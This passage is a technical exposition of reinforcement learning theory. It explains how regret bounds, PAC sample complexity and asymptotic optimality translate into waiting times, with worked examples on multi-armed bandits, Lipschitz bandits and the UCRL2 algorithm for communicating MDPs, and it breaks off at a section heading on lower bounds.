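# Regret bounds for general reinforcement learning agents as rates of approach to optimality

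## What regret, sample complexity and asymptotic optimality measure

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims for a large total reward, but starts without a description of its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes this from planning, where the agent has a true description and the only difficulty is computation. A learning agent must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot yet predict (exploration), and when it does, it gives up reward it could have had by choosing the action that already seemed best (exploitation).

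Theorists use a few kinds of guarantee to describe how much reward an agent must give up and how soon most of that loss is over. A regret bound caps the total reward lost up to a given step. A sample-complexity bound caps the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than it could. A proof of asymptotic optimality shows that the agent's performance approaches the best possible in the limit, but doesn't bound how long this takes. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the early analyses of the standard algorithms were mostly asymptotic. Such analyses offer little guidance on how much data an agent needs in a large problem. Most of the finite-time theory is one or two decades old.

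### Environments, histories and value

At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ from a finite set and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history hₜ is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards before step t. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and a deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities may depend on the whole history. For example, an environment could contain a button that gives a reward only if the agent pressed it exactly seven times in the first hour. An environment class M is the set of environments that the agent might be in, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

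The policy π and the environment μ together determine the probability of every history. To compute it, multiply the probability that π takes the recorded action by the probability that μ gives the recorded response at each step, then multiply the results across steps. Expected rewards are averages over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

An endless stream of rewards may have an infinite sum, so theorists usually discount: they give the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with weights that add up to a finite number. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define the value of a policy from a given history as

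V(π, μ, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | hₜ], where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The value is the expected weighted average of all future rewards. Dividing by Γₜ keeps it between 0 and 1 at every step. V⋆(μ, hₜ) is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same history, and Δₜ is the gap V⋆(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ). The policy π is ε-optimal at step t if Δₜ ≤ ε.

The most common choice of weights is γₜ = γᵗ for a constant discount factor γ below 1, so each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it. Chen and colleagues do not divide by Γₜ, and neither do Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, so their values run up to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1. For γ = 0.99, this changes the scale of ε by a factor of 100, and any bound that contains 1/ε² by a factor of 10,000. Comparing two published bounds without checking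 whether each divides by Γₜ can therefore be badly misleading.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the discount weight, formally the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ falls below a chosen tolerance. For a constant discount factor γ, this ratio is γᵏ whatever the agent's age, and papers often give the horizon as 1/(1−γ). That figure is best read as a unit for measuring the horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the weight, and the remainder doesn't fall below 1% until step 459.

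With other discount functions, the horizon grows over time. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study the weights γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), for which Γₜ = 1/t. An agent with these weights has a horizon about equal to its age, if the horizon is measured as the number of steps that hold half the remaining weight. They allow such functions partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted with age, and partly because the existence of asymptotically optimal agents depends on the discount function.

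Most of the finite-time theory assumes a much simpler environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes a state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. A single deterministic rule from states to actions is then optimal from every state. In the episodic version, the process restarts after a fixed number of steps H. An MDP with a single state is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose average payouts the agent does not know. MDPs are tractable because an agent can return to a state many times and average what happened there. In a general environment, as Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag stress, no history occurs twice, so the agent has no repeated trials to average over.

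### Regret and the waiting time it implies

The regret of a policy π in an environment μ after T steps is

R(T) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_T under π′ in μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T under π in μ].

Regret over T steps is the expected reward the learner loses compared with the best policy for those steps, which is chosen with full knowledge of the environment μ. It is undiscounted and never negative, and it cannot exceed T because each reward lies between 0 and 1. The best policy starts from step 1 rather than from the learner's current history, so regret includes any later reward the learner loses because of its earlier actions.

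Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T goes to zero, which means that the average loss per step vanishes. To turn a regret bound into a waiting time, choose a tolerable average loss ε, set R(T)/T ≤ ε and solve for T. If R(T) = C√T, the condition is C/√T ≤ ε, and so

T = C²/ε².

A bound of the form R(T) = C·T^(1−α) guarantees average regret of at most ε once T reaches (C/ε)^(1/α). When α = 1/2, halving ε or doubling C quadruples this time. The time also depends strongly on α, as the table shows for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

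| Regret after T steps | Steps until the average loss is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 · ln T | about 9,100 |
| 10 · T^(1/2) | 1 million |
| 10 · T^(2/3) | 1 billion |
| 10 · T^(9/10) | 10³⁰ |
| T / ln T | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

Every row is sublinear. At one microsecond per step, the wait would be about seventeen minutes for the third row and far longer than the age of the universe for the fourth.

A proof of sublinear regret with no rate therefore puts no limit on how long an agent may take to get close to optimal. Suppose an agent earns nothing for its first N steps, while the best policy earns 1 on each, and then plays perfectly. Its regret never exceeds N, so it is sublinear whether N is 10 or 10¹⁰⁰, but its average loss doesn't fall to 0.01 until step 100N. Leike and colleagues state that their results, which cover very general environments, give no concrete rate because they assume too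 little about the environment to derive one.

The constant C also deserves suspicion, because it can be large even when its expression looks simple. In a real theorem it includes the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and often a logarithm of T, and the formula T = C²/ε² squares it.

### Counting the bad steps

Sample complexity replaces the sum of losses with a count. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag count the steps at which Δₜ > ε. A policy has sample complexity Λ for accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ if

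P(number of steps t with Δₜ > ε is greater than Λ) < δ, for every μ in M.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is ε-optimal on all but Λ steps of its infinite run. Theorists call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

The bound Λ limits how many steps fail to be ε-optimal, but not when they occur. They may all come first, or the last may come after a billion good steps. The bound also limits the fraction of steps that are bad. If Λ = 10,000, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least 99% of the first million steps are ε-optimal.

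The count also ignores how far each step falls short of optimal, beyond whether the shortfall exceeds ε. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) notes that an agent can meet a PAC bound and still lose ε/2 in every episode for ever. Many algorithms designed for PAC bounds do something similar, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of optimal. A PAC bound therefore converts poorly into a regret bound. Suppose the agent makes at most c/ε² errors, each losing at most a constant amount of reward, and loses up to ε in each of the other episodes. Its total loss over T episodes is then of order c/ε² + εT. Setting ε to about T^(−1/3) minimises this total at order T^(2/3), whereas good regret algorithms for episodic MDPs achieve order √T. Dann and colleagues show that a more careful conversion would not remove this gap.

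### Optimality in the limit

For environment classes too rich for any rate, researchers ask only that the gap Δₜ shrink to nothing. The three usual versions differ in how it must do so, and each must hold for every μ in M:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1. On almost every run the agent's value converges to the best attainable.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1. On almost every run the gap vanishes on average over time.
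- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Δₜ] → 0. At a late enough step the gap, averaged over all possible runs, is as small as one likes.

Strong asymptotic optimality implies both weak asymptotic optimality and asymptotic optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. An agent that is optimal in mean may keep making them as long as their probability goes to zero, and a weakly optimal agent may do so as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero. Leike and colleagues describe optimality in mean as a PAC-like guarantee without a convergence rate: the probability of being more than ε from optimal at step t eventually drops below any δ, but at an unknown time.

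All three definitions measure value from the history the agent has reached, so an agent can count as optimal even if its earlier actions have reduced the value it can still achieve. Lattimore and Hutter remark that an agent that has entered an inescapable "hell" is optimal there, since no other policy could now do better.

### A good average and a bad present

A regret bound describes the past as a whole, so an average loss below 1% after a million steps does not imply that the agent now acts within 1% of the optimum. Leike and colleagues give a counterexample with two slot-machine arms, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1. The policy pulls the bad arm at every step that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and the good arm at all other steps. After a million steps it has pulled the bad arm 20 times, so its regret is 20 and its average loss is 0.00002. Its regret grows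 like the logarithm of T, which is about as slowly as one could hope for.

But at every step that is a power of two, the agent loses a full unit of reward. Under a constant discount factor γ, its value at each of these steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, or 0.1 for γ = 0.9. The gap therefore never converges to zero, and the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It is not optimal in mean either, because the example is deterministic and the expected gap equals the actual gap. Its sample complexity is infinite for any ε below 1 − γ. The policy is only weakly asymptotically optimal, because steps with a large gap become increasingly rare.

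Another agent pulls the bad arm at step t with probability 1/t. Like the previous agent, it returns to the bad arm infinitely often, and its expected regret after a million steps is similar, at about 14. But its value gap at step t, computed before the agent randomly chooses an arm, is at most 1/t and goes to zero, so the agent is strongly optimal in this environment. The two regret curves have the same shape, so an observer could not use them to tell the agents apart.

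Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound on all two-armed bandits with win-or-lose rewards. In their set-up the agent commits to a definite action before each episode, so each pull of the worse arm is an error. Suppose the arms have average rewards of 1/2 + ε and 1/2, and the agent, to satisfy its PAC bound, pulls the second arm at most F times with high probability. Now change the second arm's average to 1/2 + 2ε. With positive probability the agent sees the same results as before and again stops pulling that arm after finitely many pulls, although it is now the better one. The agent then loses ε per step forever, so its expected regret is linear. To have sublinear regret in both cases, an agent must keep returning to the second arm to check it.

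The simplest way to get from a good average to a statement about one policy applies to episodic problems. After running the algorithm for K episodes, we pick one of the K policies it used at random. If the expected regret is at most C·K^(1−α), then Chen and colleagues show by Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ) that from a fixed starting state the chosen policy is within C·K^(−α)/δ of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. For √K regret with C = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this takes 100 million episodes, against one million for the average alone. The method also relies on restarts, because an agent that is never reset cannot return to the situation it was in at step 40,000 and replay the policy it had then.

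Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, in which one bound on the number of errors holds for all values of ε at once with probability 1 − δ. An agent that meets it converges to optimal play with that probability, and if the bound is good enough, it also has √T regret on those runs. This does not contradict their impossibility result, because on the remaining fraction δ of runs the agent may abandon the better arm permanently, which can make the *expected* regret linear. A high-probability regret bound therefore does not guarantee a similar bound in expectation. Uniform-PAC limits the number of errors of every size, but not when they occur.

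### One time for all environments, or a time for each

The definition of sample complexity uses a single number Λ for the entire class of environments, while the definitions of asymptotic optimality take a separate limit in each environment. The first has the form "there is a time T such that for every environment …", and the second has the form "for every environment there is a time T such that …". Only the first is useful here, because the problem assumes we don't know which environment the agent is in.

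In a class of combination locks, an agent can have finite regret in every environment, but no agent can be sure of opening every lock within a fixed number of steps. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1. Each lock has a secret code, a finite string of zeros and ones, and gives no reward until the agent has entered the code, then a reward of 1 at every step forever. An agent that tries all codes of length 1, then all codes of length 2, and so on, eventually opens every lock, so its regret is finite in each environment. For codes of length 20, it needs at most about 40 million steps. In 524,288 steps, any agent can enter at most half of the roughly one million codes of length 20, so at least one of those locks is still shut with probability one half or more. The informed policy opens that lock in 20 steps. The 524,288 figure doubles with each added digit, and the class contains codes of every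 length.

Sometimes no finite uniform bound exists even with discounting. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag observe that if M contains all environments, then for any policy some environment in M makes that policy fail infinitely often. Their positive results need M to be finite, or at least compact, which means roughly that for any ε, finitely many environments approximate all the others to within ε. A theorem that holds "for all environments in the class" can be of either kind. To tell which, one has to check where the waiting time enters the statement and what it may depend on.

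### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound concerns one algorithm: this agent's regret, or its count of errors, will not exceed the stated figure in any environment of the class. A lower bound concerns all algorithms, but only the hardest environments: whatever the agent does, some environment in the class will cost it at least this much. The best worst-case guarantee that any algorithm can have,

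min over algorithms of (max over μ in M of R(T)),

is the minimax regret. When an upper and a lower bound agree up to constants or logarithms, the minimax rate is settled and the algorithm is, in that sense, as good as any.

A waiting time computed from an upper bound is thus also an upper bound, and the actual wait may be much shorter. Chen and colleagues prove two bounds for the same bandit algorithm. One holds for every set of arms and grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The other depends on how far apart the arms' payouts are, and for a fixed set of arms it grows only like log T. With the constants in the table above, the first bound gives a waiting time of a million steps and the second gives about nine thousand.

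A lower bound for one class of environments does not show that another class is equally hard. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag show that their upper bound for arbitrary finite lists of environments is nearly the best possible by constructing a list on which no algorithm does much better. For ordinary finite MDPs, where this lower bound does not apply, the same general method gives an upper bound exponential in the number of states, though the true dependence is at most quadratic.

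## Multi-armed bandits

Each of the K arms of a multi-armed bandit has a fixed reward distribution. In the simplest kind, an arm pays 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, so its mean is its chance of paying. Pulling an arm changes nothing except what the agent knows, so there is nothing to plan and no way to get stuck. The best policy always pulls the arm with the highest mean, μ*. An arm with mean μₐ has a gap Δₐ = μ* − μₐ, which is the expected loss each time the agent pulls it. If Nₐ(T) is the number of times the agent pulls arm a in T steps, then

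R(T) = sum over inferior arms of Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

To bound the regret, it is enough to bound the number of pulls of each inferior arm.

An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far can settle permanently on a worse arm. If the best arm gives no reward on its first pull and another arm gives some, the agent may never try the best arm again. Pulling a random arm with a small fixed probability prevents this, but the agent then keeps pulling worse arms at a fixed average rate, so its regret grows linearly.

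### The upper-confidence rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 that avoids both problems. The agent first pulls every arm once. At each later step t, it computes an index for each arm,

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. At step 10,000 it is 0.43 for an arm with 100 pulls and 0.096 for an arm with 2,000. It grows slowly while the agent leaves an arm alone, so the agent never rules out an arm for good.

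The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by a or more with probability at most e^(−2na²), and falls short by a or more with at most the same probability. With the bonus in place of a, this bound is t⁻⁴, so the index is almost always above the arm's true mean. An arm with the highest index is either good or one the agent knows little about, and in the latter case pulling it supplies information. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, also underlies many algorithms for Markov decision processes.

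The proof follows the same reasoning. If the agent pulls an inferior arm a at step t, then at least one of these conditions holds:

- the best arm's average is below its mean by at least its bonus;
- arm a's average is above its mean by at least its bonus;
- arm a's bonus is more than half its gap.

The bonus condition fails once arm a has had 8 ln T/Δₐ² pulls. For given numbers of pulls, each of the two conditions on averages has probability at most t⁻⁴. The numbers of pulls depend on earlier rewards, so Auer and colleagues add up the probabilities for every possible pair of numbers, of which there are at most t². The total at step t is at most 2/t², and the sum over all steps is at most π²/3, or about 3.3, however long the agent runs. Hence

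E[Nₐ(T)] ≤ 8 ln T/Δₐ² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying by Δₐ and adding over the inferior arms gives a regret of at most 8 ln T · Σ(1/Δₐ), plus a constant of about 4.3 · ΣΔₐ. The bound holds for every T and all reward distributions on [0, 1].

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, and they found the constant. For win-or-lose arms, the regret of any reasonable algorithm satisfies, as T grows,

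R(T)/ln T ≥ Σ Δₐ/KL(μₐ, μ*) in the limit.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The logarithm arises because abandoning the best arm by mistake causes so much regret. Suppose an arm has mean 0.4 and the best arm has mean 0.5. Before the agent neglects the weaker arm, it has to rule out that this arm's mean is really a little above 0.5. If it were, neglecting the arm would add regret on nearly every remaining pull, for a total proportional to T. To keep regret low in that case too, the agent must make this mistake with a probability of only about 1/T. The probability that an arm with mean μ* produces n rewards that average μₐ falls roughly like e^(−n·KL(μₐ, μ*)). Setting this equal to 1/T gives n = ln T/KL(μₐ, μ*) pulls, each of which adds Δₐ to the regret.

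"Reasonable" here means that on every bandit the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that the theorem needs such a condition because an agent that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) relaxes the condition. If the algorithm only has to keep its regret to roughly T^α, the bound still holds with its constant multiplied by 1 − α. If it only needs sublinear regret, there is no logarithmic lower bound.

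Auer and colleagues use the inequality KL(μₐ, μ*) ≥ 2Δₐ² to compare the Lai–Robbins constant with the one in the UCB1 guarantee. The inequality implies that the Lai–Robbins constant is at most 1/(2Δₐ) per arm, whereas the UCB1 constant is 8/Δₐ. Both bounds grow like ln T, but the UCB1 constant is at least 16 times as large.

### Ten arms in numbers

Take ten win-or-lose arms, one with mean 0.5 and nine with mean 0.4. Then

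KL(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.0201,

and the Lai–Robbins constant is 9 × 0.1/0.0201, or about 44.7. The UCB1 guarantee is 720 ln T + 3.9.

An agent that never pulled the best arm would lose 0.1 per step, so regret cannot exceed 0.1T. The UCB1 guarantee is weaker than this bound until about 81,000 pulls, and it exceeds the regret of choosing arms at random, 0.09 per step, until about 91,000. Even the Lai–Robbins expression, 44.7 ln T, exceeds 0.1T for the first 3,700 pulls, so it cannot describe the regret that early.

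Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, show how to estimate UCB1's actual regret. They consider a noiseless version in which each arm's average reward equals its true mean and the agent divides its pulls so that all the indices stay equal. They prove that the actual number of pulls of each arm approaches the number in the noiseless version when rewards are normally distributed and the bonus uses ln T instead of ln t. In their simulations with two arms and 3,000 pulls, the predicted regret closely matched the actual regret for gaps from 0.01 to 0.25.

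Applying their formula to the ten arms, with normal rewards of standard deviation 0.5 (that of a fair coin), takes only a few lines. The average loss is 0.01 when the agent spends a tenth of its pulls on inferior arms, so the best arm has had 0.9T pulls and each of the others T/90. The indices are level when

√(2 ln T) · (1/√(T/90) − 1/√(0.9T)) = 0.1,

which gives T ≈ 14,200 ln T, or about 171,000 pulls.

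| Basis of the estimate | Pulls until the average loss is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| UCB1 guarantee, 720 ln T + 3.9 | about 995,000 |
| Han and colleagues' formula, UCB1 bonus | about 171,000 |
| Lai–Robbins expression, 44.7 ln T | about 48,000 |
| Han and colleagues' formula, bonus halved | about 37,000 |

The factor of 16 between the guarantee and the lower bound is the product of two factors of 4. One is an artefact of the proof. An arm with mean 0.4 typically drops out of contention after 200 ln T pulls, when its bonus falls to about 0.1, but the proof allows for 800 ln T pulls, which bring the bonus down to 0.05, in case the arm's average is also too high. The other factor reflects extra pulls that UCB1 actually makes. Its bonus is wide enough to make the probability of a misleading average t⁻⁴, but about 1/t is enough, and a bonus half as wide achieves that with a quarter of the pulls.

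With the halved bonus, UCB1 also falls below the Lai–Robbins figure, which is possible because the lower bound holds only as T goes to infinity. Han and colleagues show that for UCB1 with this smaller bonus, the Lai–Robbins expression is accurate only when the gaps are well above σ√(K ln T/T), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At 37,000 pulls this threshold is about 0.027, and a gap of 0.1 is not far enough above it for the expression to be accurate.

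A bound with the right rate therefore gives little information about the waiting time unless its constant is also known. Here the guarantee is uninformative for the first 81,000 pulls, although by then the formula gives UCB1 a regret of about 1,450, a fifth of the regret from random choice. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) improves the constant to the Lai–Robbins constant by building the index from the KL divergence itself, and its bounds hold at finite times. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) reaches the same constant, also with finite-time bounds, for an index that Lai proposed in 1987.

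The bonus cannot shrink much further, however. Han and colleagues show that with a much smaller bonus, a typical run can have regret far below ln T while the expected regret still grows at least like ln T, because a few runs have very large regret. Auer and colleagues tried a variant, UCB1-TUNED, whose bonus for arms with means near 0.5 is slightly more than a third of UCB1's. One of their tests was close to the example here, with one arm of mean 0.55, nine of mean 0.45, and 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. The variant did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

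### Small gaps and the √(KT) rate

The constant in a logarithmic regret bound depends on the bandit. It contains 1/Δₐ, so it grows without limit as the gaps shrink, and no single multiple of ln T bounds the regret for all bandits with K arms. But a small gap also means a small loss per pull of a suboptimal arm. The table shows both effects for ten arms after a million pulls, where the best arm has a mean of 0.5 and the other nine have equal gaps.

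| Gap | Lai–Robbins expression | Loss if the agent never pulls the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 62,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 620,000 | 100 |

Regret cannot exceed the right-hand column, so the expression is far too large for the two smallest gaps. The hardest bandits have an intermediate gap, near 0.008, where the two columns are equal at about 7,900.

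The same trade-off gives a bound that does not depend on the gaps. For any threshold Δ, arms with gaps smaller than Δ add at most ΔT to the regret in total, and each of the others adds at most a constant multiple of ln T/Δ. The sum is of order ΔT + K ln T/Δ, which is smallest when Δ is about √(K ln T/T), and the bound is then of order √(KT ln T). More refined algorithms remove the logarithm, but Han and colleagues prove that UCB1's worst-case regret for normal rewards is of order √(KT ln T).

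No algorithm can improve on √(KT) regret by more than a constant factor. To prove this, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* considers K bandits. In each, a different arm has mean (1+ε)/2 and the others have mean 1/2. After n flips of a fair coin and n flips of a coin with bias (1+ε)/2, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most ε√n. Telling the coins apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, and doing so for every arm takes K/ε². If T is less than a small multiple of K/ε², any algorithm picks a wrong arm at each step with probability at least 1/12, on average over the K bandits. Each wrong pick adds ε/2 to the regret, so the average regret is at least εT/24. Setting ε to a small multiple of √(K/T) makes this of order √(KT). A similar construction gives the lower bound for finite lists of general environments.

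A regret of √(KT) corresponds to a waiting time of K/ε² for every bandit with K arms. For K = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000 pulls. Constants also affect the waiting time. For an upper-confidence algorithm and normal rewards with variance 1, Chen and colleagues prove a gap-free bound of 8√(KT ln(T²/δ)), where δ < 1 is a confidence parameter. Even with δ close to 1, this bound guarantees an average loss of 0.01 for 10 arms only after about 250 million pulls.

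### Finding a nearly best arm

Sometimes an agent must experiment for a while and then commit to one of K arms. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002), in *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, showed that on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) pulls are enough to find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, even if it uses the results so far to choose what to try next and when to stop.

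The proof resembles that of the Lai–Robbins bound, with the permitted error δ in place of 1/T. It compares two bandits. In the first, one arm is slightly better than the rest. In the second, one of the other arms has its mean reward raised until it is the best. If the agent rarely tries that arm, the data look much the same in both cases, and in the second case the agent chooses the wrong arm with probability above δ. To avoid this, the agent must try every arm on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ) times.

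The rate is known, but it allows a wide range of waiting times. For K = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the constants in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof give a minimum of about 1,200 pulls. A method that pulls all arms equally often, with the number of pulls set by Hoeffding's inequality, uses about 1.8 million. Prior knowledge can also change the rate. If the agent knows the list of means but not which arm has which, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the expected number of pulls falls to the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε², so the number of extra pulls needed for higher confidence no longer grows with the number of arms.

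It is also possible to bound the chance that an agent that never stops is currently pulling the wrong arm. Auer and colleagues analyse a rule that pulls the arm with the best average, except that at step t it picks an arm at random with probability cK/(d²t), where c is a tuning constant and d is no larger than the smallest gap. When c is above 5 and t is large, the chance of pulling any particular inferior arm at step t is at most about c/(d²t). In the ten-arm example with c = 10 and d = 0.1, the chance that the current pull is wrong is below 1% after about 900,000 pulls. However, the agent must know a lower bound on the gaps in advance, and in the experiments the rule's performance deteriorated quickly when c was badly chosen.

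### A continuum of arms

All these waiting times grow in proportion to K, so they are useless when there are infinitely many arms, unless pulling one arm reveals something about others. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) formalises the Lipschitz bandit problem, in which the arms are points in a space and the mean payoffs of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. The agent knows the distances but not the payoffs. For example, an arm might be a setting of d dials, each between 0 and 1, where a small turn of a dial changes the mean payoff only slightly.

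A simple approach is to lay a grid with spacing h over the d-dimensional cube and run a bandit algorithm on the grid points. There are about h⁻ᵈ of them, so learning costs about √(h⁻ᵈT). The best grid point may be worse than the best arm by about h, which costs another hT. The two costs are equal when h = T^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is then of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

up to logarithms. The average loss is of order T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a waiting time of order ε^−(d+2). This is K/ε² again, with K = ε⁻ᵈ grid points.

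For ε = 0.1, the waiting time is about 1,000 pulls with one dial and 10¹² with ten. At one microsecond per pull, 10¹² pulls take eleven and a half days. For ε = 0.01 and ten dials, the waiting time is 10²⁴ pulls, or more than 30 billion years at the same speed. The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of dials because the number of places where the best arm could be grows exponentially. This happens even though the environment has no states and no delayed rewards.

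A better algorithm cannot avoid this in the worst case. The payoff could be flat except for a small bump of height ε in one of roughly ε⁻ᵈ cells, and the agent would then have to test each cell about 1/ε² times to find it. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) notes that the known lower bound matches the rate of the uniform grid, so adaptive grids don't improve the worst-case rate.

On easier problems, the "zooming" algorithm from *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) helps by refining its grid only where payoffs look high. Its regret has the same form, but with d replaced by the zooming dimension, which measures how much of the space nearly optimal arms occupy. If the payoff falls steadily with distance from a single peak, the zooming dimension is 0 and regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors for any number of dials, although the constant can still grow quickly with d. The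 algorithm doesn't need the zooming dimension as an input, but an agent that doesn't know it cannot tell beforehand which waiting time applies.

For some sets of arms, there is no finite uniform waiting time. *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2009) proves that sublinear regret is impossible exactly when the space of arms, with any missing limit points filled in, is not compact. For example, in an infinite set of arms that are all at distance 1 from one another, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the rest, so an agent looking for the only arm that gives a reward may never reach it.

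## Finite decision processes in which every state can be reached

A poor action in a bandit problem loses reward only on that pull, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) with several states it can also move the agent to a state with low rewards, and the loss continues until the agent returns to a better one. Suppose the MDP has S states and A actions in each, the agent acts in it without restarts, and rewards are not discounted.

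Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the way back by the diameter,

D = max over pairs of states s ≠ s′ of (min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′).

An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. If the diameter is infinite, one mistake can permanently reduce the agent's reward. The diameter D is defined by a minimum over all policies, so it measures the travel time of an agent that already knows the best route, not the time needed to discover it. The diameter is at least log_A S − 3, because A actions can lead to only a limited number of states within a few steps. It has no upper limit, because some state may be hard to reach under every policy.

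In a communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward, ρ*, is the same from every starting state. Jaksch and colleagues therefore define regret as Tρ* − (r₁ + … + r_T). Its expected value differs by at most the order of the diameter D from the expected regret measured against the best policy for exactly T steps.

### How UCRL2 works

Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends the upper-confidence idea behind UCB1 from single arms to whole MDPs. It runs in episodes, although nothing resets when one ends. In an episode that begins at step t, with permitted failure probability δ, it proceeds as follows.

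1. For every pair of a state and an action, it takes the N visits so far and computes the average reward and the share of visits that led to each next state.
2. It forms the set of plausible MDPs. In a plausible MDP, each pair's mean reward is within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2N)) of the observed average. Its transition probabilities differ from the observed shares, in total over all next states, by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ)/N).
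3. Among all plausible MDPs and all policies, it finds a combination whose average reward is within 1/√t of the highest.
4. It follows that policy until it has visited some pair as often during the episode as in its whole life before. Then it starts a new episode.

Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many MDPs, but it reduces to ordinary planning if the choice among plausible transitions counts as part of the action. The agent gives every state a value u of 0 and then repeatedly updates it:

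u(s) ← max over actions of [highest plausible reward + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)u(s′)].

To find the inner maximum, the agent sorts the states by value, adds half the permitted difference to the probability of the best state, and subtracts the same amount from the probabilities of the worst ones. Each round of updates takes about S²A operations.

The doubling rule in step 4 limits the number of episodes to SA log₂(8T/SA), or about 3,000 in a million steps when S = 20 and A = 10. The limit matters because a change of policy can waste the steps the agent has taken toward a state it hasn't yet reached, adding as much as D to the regret.

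### Why optimism pays

If the true MDP is plausible, the average reward the agent expects is at least ρ*, apart from the small planning error. As with UCB1, the agent then either does well or learns something. If it earns less than it expects, the true MDP must differ from the optimistic one at state-action pairs the agent has been visiting. The confidence sets limit the size of that difference, and they shrink as the agent visits those pairs.

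The proof puts a price on each visit. In the optimistic plan, the values of two states never differ by more than D, since from the worse state the agent could travel to the better one in D steps on average and miss at most D rewards. An error in the transition probabilities that totals d therefore changes the expected value of the next state by at most dD/2. The true and the optimistic probabilities each lie within one confidence width of the observed shares, so d is at most two widths. The price of a visit is thus at most

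D · √(14S ln(2AT/δ)/N),

plus a smaller term for errors in the rewards. It remains to add up 1/√N over T steps. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly over all SA pairs, and it never exceeds (√2 + 1)√(SAT). Multiplying the factors gives D · √S · √(SAT), which is DS√(AT). With the constants included, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

R(T) ≤ 34 · DS√(AT ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T > 1 and every starting state. The agent needs to know S and A but not D.

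### The lower bound

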